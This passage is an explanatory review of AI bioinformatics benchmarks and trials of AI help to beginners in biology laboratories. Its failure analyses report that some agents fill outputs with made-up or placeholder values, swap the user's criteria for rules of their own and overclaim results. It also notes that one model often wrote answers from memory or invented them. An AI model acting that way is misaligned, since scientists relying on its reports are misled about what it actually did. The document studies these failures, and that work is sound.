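These scores are much higher than the 39.5% that Opus 4.6 got on the full BixBench in the same harness. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits Phylo's view that unclear questions were lowering the agents' scores. It also means CompBioBench avoids most of the judgement calls in ordinary research. OpenAI calls both benchmarks realistic but narrowly scoped. Newer tests, such as *BixBench3* (2026) and the one in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, cover whole studies or analyses that depend heavily on judgement.

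CompBioBench's questions and data are public. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns that people have to keep their agents away from solutions posted online, which will get harder as more solutions appear.

### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic independently built a benchmark, BioMysteryBench, on the same principle. *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) illustrates the objection to using scientists' conclusions as an answer key with metformin, a diabetes drug that works better for some patients than others. In 2011, researchers linked a genetic variant to a good response. A year later, a study of people at risk of diabetes found no such link. A later analysis pooling five groups of patients found a real but smaller link. A benchmark based on any one of these studies would have marked the other two conclusions wrong.

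BioMysteryBench has 99 questions whose answers come from known facts about the samples. For instance, the agent may have to work out which gene scientists had switched off, which organ some cells came from, which two samples belong to the parents of a third, or which virus had infected a patient. A separate laboratory test had already identified the virus. Each question writer also had to submit an analysis showing that the data contained evidence for the answer. This is easier than solving the question, since a writer who knows which gene was switched off only has to check that gene.

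The agent can install software and use public databases, and only its final answer counts. The data come from public repositories, so an agent that recognised a dataset might be able to look it up.

Up to five experts tried each question. Anthropic calls 76 of the questions "human-solvable" because at least one expert solved them, and the other 23 "human-difficult" because none did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the human-solvable questions and 23.5% on the human-difficult ones.

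Neither label says how good a typical expert is. If each expert has a probability p of solving a question, and the experts work independently, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^5

If each expert has a 25% chance of solving a question, the chance that at least one of five solves it is 76%. Experts who each solved only a quarter of the questions could therefore have produced roughly the same split between human-solvable and human-difficult questions, if all the questions were equally hard and five people tried each one. In that case, a score of 77% on the human-solvable questions would be far better than a typical expert's. Some of the human-difficult questions may have gone unsolved by chance, and a sixth expert might have solved them. The Decoder also points out that a larger or different panel might have done better.

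Anthropic's later system cards report higher scores:

| Model | Date of report | Human-solvable | Human-difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 | 36.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 88.5% | 42.4% |
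| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.1% | 49.4% |

The April rows are the clearest evidence in this area that a better model makes a large difference, because all three models answered the same questions. The July rows are not comparable with the earlier ones because Anthropic had removed three of the human-solvable questions and six of the human-difficult ones after outside feedback. Mythos 5's score on the human-solvable questions rose by five points between the June and July reports. Even if Mythos 5 had always failed the three removed questions, removing them would have added just over three points, so something else in the test or the runs must have changed too.

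Anthropic had already discarded four unsolved questions as faulty before the launch. Ten of the 27 questions that no expert could solve have now been removed, compared with three of the 76 that someone solved. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting questions that nobody can answer also tends to select faulty ones. Only 17 human-difficult questions remain, so the three-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 amounts to half a question.

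Safety filters can lower these scores too, as in the version that Vals AI runs, where a blocked task counts as a failure.

### How Claude solved questions that the experts could not

Anthropic read the records of Opus 4.6's attempts and found that its breadth of knowledge was one of two main reasons for its successes. The model could often recognise a pattern or a sequence directly where the human experts had used a database or a special program, and it could combine facts that a person would have had to gather from many papers. On one human-solvable question, however, relying on what it already knew led it to the wrong answer.

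The other was persistence. When Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer that most of them produced. People can do this too, but each extra method may take them an afternoon.

### Reliable and lucky successes

Each model attempted every question five times, which makes it possible to tell a dependable method from a lucky one. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview analyse the results, and its own researchers thought that the analysis held up. It covers the questions that a model solved at least once:

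| | Solved 4 or 5 times out of 5 | Solved only 1 or 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, human-solvable | 86% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6, human-difficult | 44% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6, human-solvable | 75% | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, human-difficult | 22% | 56% |

On the human-solvable questions, Opus 4.6 mostly either had a method that worked or did not. On the human-difficult ones, nearly half of its correct answers were to questions it usually got wrong. Some of these may have been guesses. An agent that picks at random from ten organs has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

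The human-difficult percentages are consistent with each model solving only nine questions, of which Opus 4.6 solved four reliably and Sonnet 4.6 solved two reliably. The contrast with the human-solvable questions is probably real, but the difference between the two models is only two questions.

A scientist can guard against errors by running the analysis several times and taking the majority answer. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it is right only 20% of the time, that falls to 6%. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions the agent usually gets right and reduces it on the rest, which may be why it didn't help the weak models of early 2025. With Opus 4.6 in Axon, voting raised the score on the cleaned BixBench questions from 89% to 92%.

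Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but runs can also agree on a wrong answer. On three of the cleaned BixBench questions, Axon gave the same answer in all five runs, and none of the three answers matched the answer key. A sixth run would not have exposed the assumption behind those answers, but a colleague might have exposed it by asking what "essentiality" meant.

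## Can AI carry out the analysis of a whole study?

By autumn 2026, the best AI agents could reproduce about half of the data files behind a published biology study if someone told them which methods to use. They did worse when they had to choose the methods themselves, and the highest reported score on the main test of that skill was 37%. A whole study is harder than the short analyses in CompBioBench or BioMysteryBench because an early mistake can spoil all the later steps that depend on it.

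### How errors build up

Errors accumulate over the steps of an analysis as they do over the facts behind a literature summary. If an agent gets each of a study's ten steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 60% of its studies will be free of mistakes. But real errors are not independent. An agent that swaps the labels of the treated and untreated samples at the start can run every later program perfectly and still report each gene's change in the wrong direction. An accuracy of 95% per step could therefore leave anywhere from 50% of studies fully correct, if no two errors fell in the same study, to 95%, if every study with an error had all ten steps wrong.

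Agents also repair some of their mistakes. An agent that gets an impossible result at step six may go back to step two. If it caught and fixed half of its errors, and the rest were independent, about 78% of its studies would be correct. But an agent may also lose track of earlier decisions in a long session and make more errors towards the end. Researchers therefore have to test long analyses directly. When Ai2 (2026) tested complete research projects, an agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps and still failed the project.

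### Reproducing published studies

Edison Scientific's *BixBench3*, from August 2026, has 20 tasks, each based on a published study. The agent gets the study's raw data, 67 GB on average, and has to produce four to 14 output files, such as a table of gene activity or a list of genes that changed, for a total of 138 across all tasks. In one task, the agent studies how losing the gene *tcer-1* affects a small worm, *C. elegans*. It has to analyse two kinds of RNA from normal and mutant worms, each kind separately, then combine the results to find genes whose regulation changed in both.

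Each agent had 24 hours on a computer with 32 processors. It could install software and download reference data, but another language model reviewed its other web requests and blocked any for the original paper or its processed results.

A program compares each output with the published version. For a table of gene activity, it scores how well the rows match, how well the columns match, and how closely the numbers agree. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the three. The pass mark is 0.80, so an output with three equal scores needs about 0.93 on each to pass.

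To help set that mark, experts rated how well 25 outputs from the model GLM 5.2 kept the biological meaning of the original. The outputs they considered mostly accurate or better had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. Some of these outputs presumably scored below the average and would have failed, so the benchmark may be somewhat stricter than a biologist would be, although 25 outputs from one model are limited evidence.

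GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score at launch, 0.48, meaning on average 48% of a study's outputs passed. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. Twenty tasks are too few to rank models whose scores are this close.

Scores were much lower on the largest datasets. The 13 models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. The drop may be due as much to computing limits as to the biology. Large files leave less time to recover from a failed run, and the biggest dataset, at 241 GB, would take up nearly half of the 500 GB disk before the agent had produced any intermediate files. The large datasets may also come from harder kinds of experiment.

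The pass rate rose and then fell as the chain of steps grew longer. Outputs made directly from the raw data passed 30% of the time, those two steps away 44%, and those three or more steps away 24%. If errors only accumulated, the second group should have done worse than the first. The comparison isn't exact because different studies contribute to each group, but some small errors probably disappear along the way. For example, slightly wrong read counts may fail the numerical check and still lead to nearly the right list of changed genes.

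The most important limitation is that the agents did not have to design the analysis, because the instructions name the tools, settings, comparisons and filters from the original paper. Without these details, an agent could fail by choosing a valid method whose numbers differed from the published ones. A score of 0.48 therefore measures how well an agent carries out someone else's plan. The score also depends on the published results being right. There is no score for a skilled human analyst given the same instructions.

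### How the agents failed

Edison Scientific had GPT-5.5 review every run and label what went wrong, using ten types of failure:

| Stage | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Setting up | Never got the necessary software or reference files working |
| Reading the data | Misread the files or mixed up samples; left out some of the data |
| Running the analysis | Used a different method from the one specified; used the right method with the wrong settings; wasted the available time; kept repeating a command that had failed |
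| Delivering the results | Used the wrong file format; filled in made-up or placeholder values; stopped before producing every file |

Stopping early and repeating failed commands were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. In the highest-scoring quarter, only one of 65 runs stopped early and none got stuck repeating a command. Wrong settings were less common among the worst runs, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before its settings matter. GPT-5.5 had the scores when it assigned the labels, which may have biased it toward finding faults in failed runs.

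Some failures would hardly matter to a human reader. Claude Opus 5 ranked only seventh, largely because it broke the formatting rules on three tasks. On one of them it renamed the columns, and the grading program treated them as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 would have scored 0.455 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.458. A person could fix the column names in a minute, but the wrong names might crash the next program in an automated pipeline.

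### Running time and cost

An average run took 6.8 hours and cost $43 in model fees, not counting the rent of the computer. The most expensive run cost $525. Paying more did not reliably buy better results, as scores and average costs from the *BixBench3* leaderboard in October 2026 show:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback model | 0.515 | $65.07 |
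| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $33.88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.470 | $13.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | $15.34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.369 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | $129.14 |

The best score rose by only 0.04 between August and October, or about one more correct output in every three or four studies. Costs fell much more. GPT-6 Sol nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score at 40% of the cost, and GPT-6 Luna reached three quarters of that score for about a dollar.

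At these prices, a correct output from GPT-5.6 Sol costs roughly $10. But a scientist with new data has no published answer to check the outputs against, so someone has to work out which half to trust, and that person's time could easily cost more than the agent.

### Choosing the method

OpenAI designed GeneBench-Pro to test the decisions that are already made for the agent in *BixBench3*. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 129 problems, mostly in genetics, that expand an earlier set called GeneBench. The agent gets messy data files, a few sentences of background and a quantity to estimate. It has to decide which data to exclude, what to correct for and which statistical method to use. Each problem has three to 13 decisions (median six) where a plausible mistake leads to a different answer.

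One problem concerns screening for an invented recessive disease, which a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. Given a woman of, for example, African ancestry who has tested negative, the agent has to estimate the chance that she is a carrier anyway, and then the chance that her child with a random man from a list of potential partners will have the disease.

If c is the share of carriers in her group and s is the share of carriers that the test detects, and the test never gives a false positive, her remaining risk is

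c(1 − s) / (c(1 − s) + 1 − c)

In a made-up example, 10% of the group are carriers and the test detects 70% of them, so her risk of being a carrier after a negative test is 0.03 / 0.93, or 3.2%. If the agent uses the 90% detection rate that applies to everyone else, it gets 1.1%. In the actual problem, the test is worse at detecting one type of mutation in people of African ancestry, and the agent has to discover this from a table of control samples. It also has to reject a harmless stretch of DNA that looks like a mutation, and to estimate the partners' risk for the whole list, not only for the men who took the test. Missing any of these points leads to a wrong answer, and the agent has to get all five requested numbers right to pass.

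### Why the data are simulated

Each decision in an analysis of real data may have several reasonable options. Suppose a problem involves six decisions, and at each one there is a 10% chance that a good analyst picks a valid option the question writer did not think of. Even an analyst who made no mistakes would pass only 0.9^6, or 53%, of such problems. The benchmark would seem difficult because valid analyses were marked wrong, and longer problems would make it seem more difficult.

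Li and Ho avoid this by generating the data themselves. Because they know what they put in, they can include enough evidence to rule out all but one answer. They then check that plausible but wrong analyses give clearly different results, and that small differences in choices such as a quality cut-off do not change the outcome. The answer key holds the best estimate that can be made from the files, which can differ slightly from the number used to generate them, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin may give 53 heads.

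This design makes the problems less realistic. Someone planted every flaw in the data and left a clue to it, and every problem has an answer. Real files often lack proper documentation, and sometimes the data cannot settle the question. Li and Ho acknowledge that their problems do not reproduce the size or peculiarities of real studies. Some of the invented biology is also odd. The published answers to the screening problem imply that about 28% of the potential partners are carriers, whereas about 4% of people of northern European descent are carriers for cystic fibrosis.

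Simulation doesn't guarantee a correct answer key either. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found mistakes, including a faulty formula in one simulation and a standard genetic method implemented wrongly in the answer key. Li and Ho corrected these and withdrew two other problems. The 47 problems without outside review may well contain similar errors.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

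GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and 4.9% for GPT-5.2. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 16.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 3.7% of the time with its reasoning switched off.

If every problem had six independent decisions, a pass rate of 28.7% would mean getting about 81% of the decisions right, since 0.81^6 is about 0.28. GPT-5.2's 4.9% would mean about 60%. A moderate improvement at each decision can therefore multiply the pass rate, and a model that made 95% of the decisions correctly would pass about 74% of the problems. These estimates are only a rough guide, because failures were concentrated in certain problems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one of its repeated attempts at 46% of the problems and solved another 30% at least half the time.

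Li and Ho read some of the models' explanations and found that weaker models often noticed a problem without changing the analysis enough to deal with it. In one case, the data came from measuring a protein through six of its fragments, two of which responded to a genetic variant differently from the rest. GPT-5.5 corrected the measurements for other faults and then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the two that differed. Li and Ho chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. One outside reviewer, quoted by OpenAI, thought most of the agents weren't cautious enough about irregular data.

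The reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. A model would be much cheaper, at a few dollars in fees per problem, but nobody has published a pass rate for human experts. One reviewer, a geneticist at UCLA, thought a graduate student would struggle without repeated advice from a supervisor.

In September, OpenAI reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score had risen by nearly four points since June, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or the settings. The five-point gap between the September scores is therefore a better measure of progress than the eight-point rise from Sol's June score to Astra's.

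A correct final number can also come from a bad analysis. Pham and Hy (2026) reviewed 109 AI systems and 28 benchmarks in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, and argue that evaluators should judge the whole workflow, including whether someone else could repeat it. GeneBench-Pro tasks include an ungraded explanation, and *BixBench3* requires a methods section that does not count towards the score. Grading the workflow would catch lucky answers, but graders would have to decide which of several reasonable methods to accept, which is the problem simulation was meant to solve.

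### Following instructions through a long session

Scientists often give an agent one step at a time and look at the result before asking for the next. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 97 tasks with 662 steps in total. Its datasets were at most 8.4 GB, much smaller than those in *BixBench3*, so computing power was less of an obstacle.

Average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57, with Claude Opus 5 highest. These scores include partial credit and overstate how dependable the agents were. On steps that required more than choosing from a fixed set of answers, only 15% to 24% of first attempts reached 0.7, the level Shaked and Nagisetty treated as good enough.

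Every model did worse after the first step, and worse on steps that depended on its own earlier answers. Errors may have accumulated, but later steps may also be harder in themselves, and the study did not separate the two explanations. Giving the agent the correct earlier results and measuring how much its later scores improved could separate them.

In a second version of the test, the agents learned when an answer was not good enough and could try twice more. Average scores rose to between 0.54 and 0.67. Some of this improvement probably came from guesswork, since an agent can keep loosening a cut-off until its list of genes passes. Scientists can't give this feedback unless they already know the answer.

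The most common failure was returning far too many or too few results. Agents often replaced the rule in the instructions with one of their own. Some returned a fixed number of top genes for every group of cells when the instructions set a different criterion. Others tested only genes they had chosen themselves, instead of all the genes in the dataset. Grok 4.3 was unusual in often writing its answers from memory or making them up.

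Opus 5 sorted these failures into types, and nobody compared its judgements with a human's. Some of the instructions may also have been unclear, which would make the agents' choices more reasonable than they look. Even so, these errors are easy to miss because a list of the top 50 genes looks as plausible as a list of every gene that meets the stated cut-off. Scientists who specify a cut-off should check the code to confirm that the agent used it.

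### What users ask for

Benchmark writers try to make their questions clear and complete, but people using an agent often don't. For K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues randomly sampled 200 user sessions with K-Dense's agent and kept the 178 that all nine models could run and did not refuse. About a third were in the life sciences and another third in medicine. Each model got only the user's first message and any attached files, and could not ask questions. Dropping the requests that any model refused probably removed some of the more sensitive biology.

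The three graders opened the files each run produced and also judged whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up. By majority vote, Claude Opus 5 met this standard on 75% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 71%. These figures are much higher than the GeneBench-Pro scores, but the graders had no answer key. Across all nine models, the strictest grader approved 22% of runs and the most lenient 49%.

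The most common fault was overclaiming, which graders found in 31% of their assessments. Every model scored higher for communication (7.3 out of 10 on average) than for scientific accuracy (6.2). This is a problem for a busy scientist, who is likely to judge a report first by how well it reads. Nearly half of all runs produced no output file, although some requests needed only a written answer.

The better models checked their work far more often. Opus 5 made about 24 checks per run, while Gemma 4, one of the weakest models, made fewer than one. But for most models, a model's longer runs scored slightly lower than its shorter ones, probably because an agent that takes many steps is often stuck.

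### LifeSciBench

OpenAI's LifeSciBench covers more than data analysis. Its 750 expert-written tasks fall into seven types of work: handling evidence, analysing data, designing experiments and molecules, scientific reasoning, troubleshooting and planning, applying laboratory findings to patients, and communicating results. Most tasks need several steps, about four on average, but the model gives only one final answer, so each task is closer to a piece of a study than to a whole one.

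GPT-Rosalind's pass rate in June 2026 was 36.1%, well ahead of GPT-5.5's 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 23.6%. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-Rosalind did best at communication and at applying findings to patients, earning just over 70% of the points on each. It was weaker on tasks that needed an exact output, such as a DNA sequence or a chemical structure, where its extra training had brought almost no improvement over GPT-5.5.

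It also passed 45% of LifeSciBench's text-only tasks but only 28% of those that came with files or web links. The strongest models on K-Bench scored almost as well when a request included files as when it didn't. Newer models may be better at reading files, or the LifeSciBench tasks with files may have been harder for other reasons.

On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Its answers there contained a lot of correct material but usually lacked something essential, such as a required calculation. An expert might find such an answer useful as a draft.

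OpenAI's later scores of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol are hard to compare with these because the results table does not label them as pass rates or as average shares of the points. They would be far above GPT-Rosalind's 36% if they are pass rates, but only slightly above its 58% if they are averages.

### When developers test their own models

OpenAI built both GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench, and its models came first on both. Liu and colleagues disclose this and advise readers to take it into account. A company can gain an advantage without cheating because it decides which skills to test, which rivals to include and how to run them, and its staff know what earns a high score when they train the next model. LifeSciBench's first results included three OpenAI models and no Claude model, and OpenAI's September table gives no competitor's score on either benchmark.

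GPT-5.6 Sol was both a grader and one of the models tested in K-Bench, so a preference for its own writing may have affected the results. Sol scored Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two graders did, even though Brueckner and colleagues had removed the models' names. In the combined results, Sol led Opus 5 by only 0.4 points. This kind of bias can't affect GeneBench-Pro, which compares numbers with a fixed key.

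Some evidence supports OpenAI's reported results. OpenAI used its own models to find weaknesses in the GeneBench-Pro problems and make the problems harder, which should have put those models at a disadvantage. It has also published ten of the problems and given another 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent testing. Most models score lower on those 50 than on the full set, so lower independent scores would not by themselves show that OpenAI had exaggerated its results.

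Comparing the two main benchmarks shows why independent results are needed. On *BixBench3*, which another company runs, GLM 5.2 scored 0.46 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.48. On GeneBench-Pro, they scored 4.6% and 28.7%. GLM 5.2 may be good at carrying out a plan but poor at making one, and all-or-nothing grading would widen the gap in scores. GeneBench-Pro may also favour the way OpenAI's models approach a problem. A test of method choice from an organisation that doesn't sell models would help distinguish these explanations.

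## Do high scores mean useful help in the laboratory?

High test scores have so far poorly predicted how much AI helps in the laboratory. In the largest trial, beginners who had the best language models of mid-2025 did not finish a demanding set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than beginners who had only the internet. Models have since improved a cloning procedure and designed proteins that bind their targets. In both cases people chose the problem and arranged the experiments, and in the protein work specialised models did part of the design.

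### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people recruited around Boston, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with language models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

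The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety filters. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and cloning questions, so the trial is close to a direct test of how much models with high scores help beginners.

There were five tasks: pipetting small volumes accurately, keeping human cells growing, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and nobody told them which materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

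The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. They chose these because the trial was mainly about whether AI could help a beginner misuse biology, but many ordinary laboratories need the same skills. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

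| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. That was well below what most forecasters expected, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

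### How much the trial can rule out

The usual way to compare the groups is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

On the core tasks, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

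Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

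The successes also seem to have come from a few unusually capable people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had finished all three core tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have finished all three. The real figures were two to three times as high, so the same people tended to succeed at both. There were so few of these people that the results depend a lot on which group they happened to be in.

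AI looks slightly more helpful when the tasks are considered separately. Its clearest advantage was in cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

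I would not put much weight on the P values, though.

The tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would give p-values roughly twice as large. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on several tasks, which raises the chance that at least one shows a benefit by luck. Leaving out people with poor attendance can bias a comparison if AI affected who kept coming.

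After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because someone who completes the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five. If a few more people in one group start a task, that group can be ahead at every step.

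Together, the results fit a modest benefit better than none. They count against the idea that a beginner with a chatbot can work like a specialist, even though the trial's models included o3, which had outscored most of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Beginners gained much more on written tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners answered written biology questions with or without language models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet, on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline.

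The figures 4.16 and 1.42 cannot be compared directly, because one is for accuracy on questions and the other is for success at a laboratory task. But both studies compared beginners who had a model with beginners who had none, and the benefit was large and clear only when the work was done entirely on a computer.

Few other studies have tested people in the laboratory. In a ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), beginners with AI completed more of the laboratory goals than those without it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of the field by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the pilot was too small for a significant result. Active Site plans to repeat its trial but does not seem to have published a second round yet.

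### Trained scientists and newer models

The trial provides almost no direct evidence about trained scientists. They might gain less than beginners because they already know much of the information a model can provide, or more because they can spot a wrong reagent, ask better follow-up questions and carry out good suggestions properly. Hong and colleagues think these abilities may explain why AI has seemed more useful in collaborations with trained researchers.

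Nobody seems to have published a randomised bench trial that would answer this question. Anthropic has reported that biologists with PhDs did better on written planning exercises with its models than with the internet alone, but the beginners in the study above also made a large gain on paper, and it did not carry over to the laboratory. NTI's interviewees described scientists using models mostly as thinking partners, to summarise papers or suggest a better experimental question, and a trial that counts completed procedures would not measure most of that.

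The trial's models were out of date before the results appeared. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, released to a limited group in June 2026, scored higher than any earlier model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. The benefit in the laboratory has probably grown since 2025, but it is hard to guess by how much, because the 2025 models already had impressive scores and helped little in the trial.

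Some of the obstacles in the trial were model faults that developers can fix, such as participants' difficulty getting correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models for the cloning task. Later agents that could run code made few sequence errors, although most of their complete cloning plans still failed in simulation. Better models help less when a person's cells die because of poor sterile technique.

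### GPT-5 and a better cloning procedure

OpenAI tested the models' ideas more directly, without a beginner in the experiment. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt with the start-up Red Queen Bio to improve a standard cloning procedure using GPT-5. The procedure inserts a gene for a fluorescent protein into a common plasmid and gets the plasmid into bacteria. The measure was the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA, and the baseline was a widely used commercial kit.

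In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten ways to join the DNA. Scientists tried them and gave the model the best results before the next round. In a separate single round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways to get the DNA into the bacteria. The scientists used standard prompts and added no ideas of their own.

The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the baseline. Most of the gain came from a simple change to the way the bacteria take up DNA. Spinning the cells down and removing half of the liquid to concentrate them increased the number of correct clones 36-fold. The more original idea, adding two proteins that help matching DNA ends find each other, increased it 2.6-fold. Multiplying the two gains gives 94-fold, so the changes worked together nearly as well as if they had been independent. OpenAI calls the combined effect "additive", but adding the gains would give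 only about a 38-fold improvement.

The final result held up in three repeat experiments, so it is good evidence that a model can propose a change that works. The early results were less reliable because the scientists tested each variant only once in the first screen. Many of the best variants did worse when retested. This usually happens when the top results are picked from many single measurements, because some score well by luck.

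The experiment compared GPT-5's procedure with an unmodified kit, not with what a good molecular biologist could have achieved in the same number of attempts. Other researchers had already improved this type of reaction about 2.5-fold with a different protein and reported a similar way of concentrating the cells. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining reaction to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

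The title of Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) slightly overstates the model's role, because people chose a safe problem with a clear measure and results within a day or two, and then did the laboratory work. A robot also tried one of the early procedures. Its relative improvement was close to the scientists' (2.1-fold, compared with 2.4-fold), but it produced about a tenth as many colonies.

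Automation can do more of the work when experiments are repetitive. NTI reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, in a project to make proteins more cheaply. But NTI's experts said such laboratories mostly automate particular workflows and can't yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

### Proteins designed with GPT-6

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a test of a harder task, designing protein structures and sequences, which is usually done by specialised models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, its models can do this with reasoning and code. Their success rate in laboratory experiments still trailed that of specialised models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

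GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 candidates tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, including at least one for each of the five targets.

The natural comparison is RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, whose original paper reported a 19% success rate. The 95% interval for 35 out of 322 is about 8% to 15%, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Differences in the targets or the laboratory tests may explain it, since some proteins are much easier to bind than others. RFdiffusion is also no longer the newest specialised tool, since the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3 in December 2025.

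It is hard to say how much of the 10.9% is due to GPT-6.2, because the score is for a combination of models. A good shape is useless without a sequence that folds into it, and filtering out weak candidates before testing raises the success rate of the rest. The result does show that a general-purpose model can do a central part of the design.

In a second round of experiments, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing proteins and succeeded much more often. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These problems are easier because the starting protein already binds and the model has to preserve that binding.

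OpenAI also reported that a newer internal model beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computational test of protein design, by 43.7% to 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. Nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's advantage in the laboratory. Binding is also an early step towards a drug, since a protein can bind its target without changing what the target does, or turn out to be unstable or toxic.

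### Robin and Kosmos

Other agents have received credit for scientific findings, not only for better procedures or designs. *BixBench3* cites two, Robin and Kosmos, but it is not an independent source, since Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark, also develops Kosmos.

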